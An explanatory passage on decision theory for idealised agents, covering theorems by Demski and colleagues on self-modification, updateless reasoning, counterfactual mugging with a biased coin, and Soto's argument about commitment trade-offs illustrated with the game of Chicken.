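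The first theorem of Demski and colleagues is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a decision made by its later self.

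The second theorem is about an agent that chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than 2/3 confident that its other choice is red, it will press red, although it would do better to press green twice. Such an agent might well want to rewrite itself. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent never faces such situations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

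The third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Each self-modification may force only one response, and this response may not itself be a self-modification. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Forcing a later response is worth the same as doing something outwardly identical now and then giving that response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later response.
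3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that best combination if it leaves the later response to its own later calculation.
4. It knows that its later self will choose by maximising expected utility, and it assumes that this choice will fit with its present one.

Self-modification therefore can't be strictly better than leaving the later self unchanged. The agent only needs to know how its later self will choose, not which action it will take.

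The third step assumes a form of omniscience, because it requires the agent to value "whatever my calculation picks" at least as highly as the act it will actually pick. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. In the earlier choice among six trial division programs, the best was worth 7.49, but finding this out took 299 divisions. Under this assumption, the agent would have to value whatever its calculation picks at 7.49 or more before doing any of those divisions. The proof also needs credences about the agent's own credences, and the known method for handling these without contradiction is not computationally feasible.

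Demski and colleagues therefore treat the theorems as a first step and turn to agents that are uncertain about their own computations. They expect logical induction to be the basis for such agents, but note that an updateless agent would then follow the nearly arbitrary credences of a logical inductor at an early stage of its computation. They want the agent to act as if it had learned from later computation whenever doing so would benefit it.

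They illustrate the aim with a version of counterfactual mugging where the predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After three heads in three tosses, the probability is 4/5, so the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. If the predictor instead considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, and pays in proportion to how often the agent would hand over the $10, the agent should pay no matter which tosses it has seen.

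An updateless agent should thus use a piece of information exactly when the predictor takes it for granted in its own reasoning. Extending this rule to computation would solve much of the problem of bad early credences. The agent could use everything it had proved about primes, for example, except the result on which the deal depends. But Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. If the observation is the agent's whole set of credences, the sentence describing it is too long for the inductor to have a credence in it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its credences consistently to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further conditions would allow a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

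### Whether an agent can avoid the trade-off

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no such theory will remove the underlying conflict. For each decision, an agent must choose between letting its actions depend on a logical fact, so that it can use the fact wherever it helps, and keeping its actions independent of the fact, so that it can coordinate with the selves it would have been had the fact been different. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

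Soto sees the same conflict in bargaining, and uses Chicken as an example. Two drivers head towards each other and can each swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving, and −100 if they crash. They could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 5 to each. But a driver with a credence of 0.96 that the other will give way to a firm commitment expects 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100, or 5.6, from committing immediately. Thinking longer might reveal that the other driver has already committed, and swerving would then be the best response. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit before they think, but they crash if both do.

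Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that a well-designed updateless agent can learn freely, but argues that the earlier self has to decide which actions may depend on which information before it knows much about either. If its credences are bad at that stage, as the two drivers' are, the agent will stick to its plan even after learning of its mistake.

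Another reply recommends a policy that gives the other side a reason to think before committing. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent can go straight 5% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, which is less than the 5 from agreeing to toss a coin. The policy works against an opponent that foresees the response, but it lowers the agent's own expected utility from 0 to −5 if the opponent has committed anyway. Soto adds that an opponent might commit to punishing agents that do this, so the best policy still depends on what each side believes at the start.

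Some philosophers would question whether the agent needs to pay. Sylvester Kollin points out that an agent following "sophisticated choice", a standard theory of planning, refuses to pay and is still consistent over time. It predicts that it won't pay after learning the result, so it never makes a plan to pay that it would later break. Dai answers that such an agent would still choose to become one that pays, if it could do so before learning the result. That is a defect only if a decision theory ought to recommend itself, an assumption that the argument about writing a successor program also relies on.

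The simplest proposal in the discussion is to be updateless about observations but not about computations. Such an agent pays after losing an ordinary coin toss, but not after losing one decided by a digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it doesn't depend on the credences it had when it had barely begun to reason. It would lose the deal over *n*, but the commenter who proposed the rule expects such deals to be rare and suggests that the agent could bind itself in some other way when one came up. Soto doubts that computation can be cleanly separated from observation, since someone who reads a digit of pi off a screen seems to be doing both. He also thinks that agents following the rule might lose out to others that commit early, and that the agent would have to choose how to bind itself before it had thought much about it.

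The last objection is weaker when the agent can foresee the deal. Before running the test, the agent could give 4 to a third party, with instructions to hand it over if *n* is prime and return it otherwise. The agent can tell that this is worth 3 using only its current credence about *n*, and after making the deposit it can compute as much as it likes. A deposit does not help with offers that depend on how the agent would have behaved in situations it never foresaw. For those, the agent would still need a general policy for responding to the results of its own reasoning.
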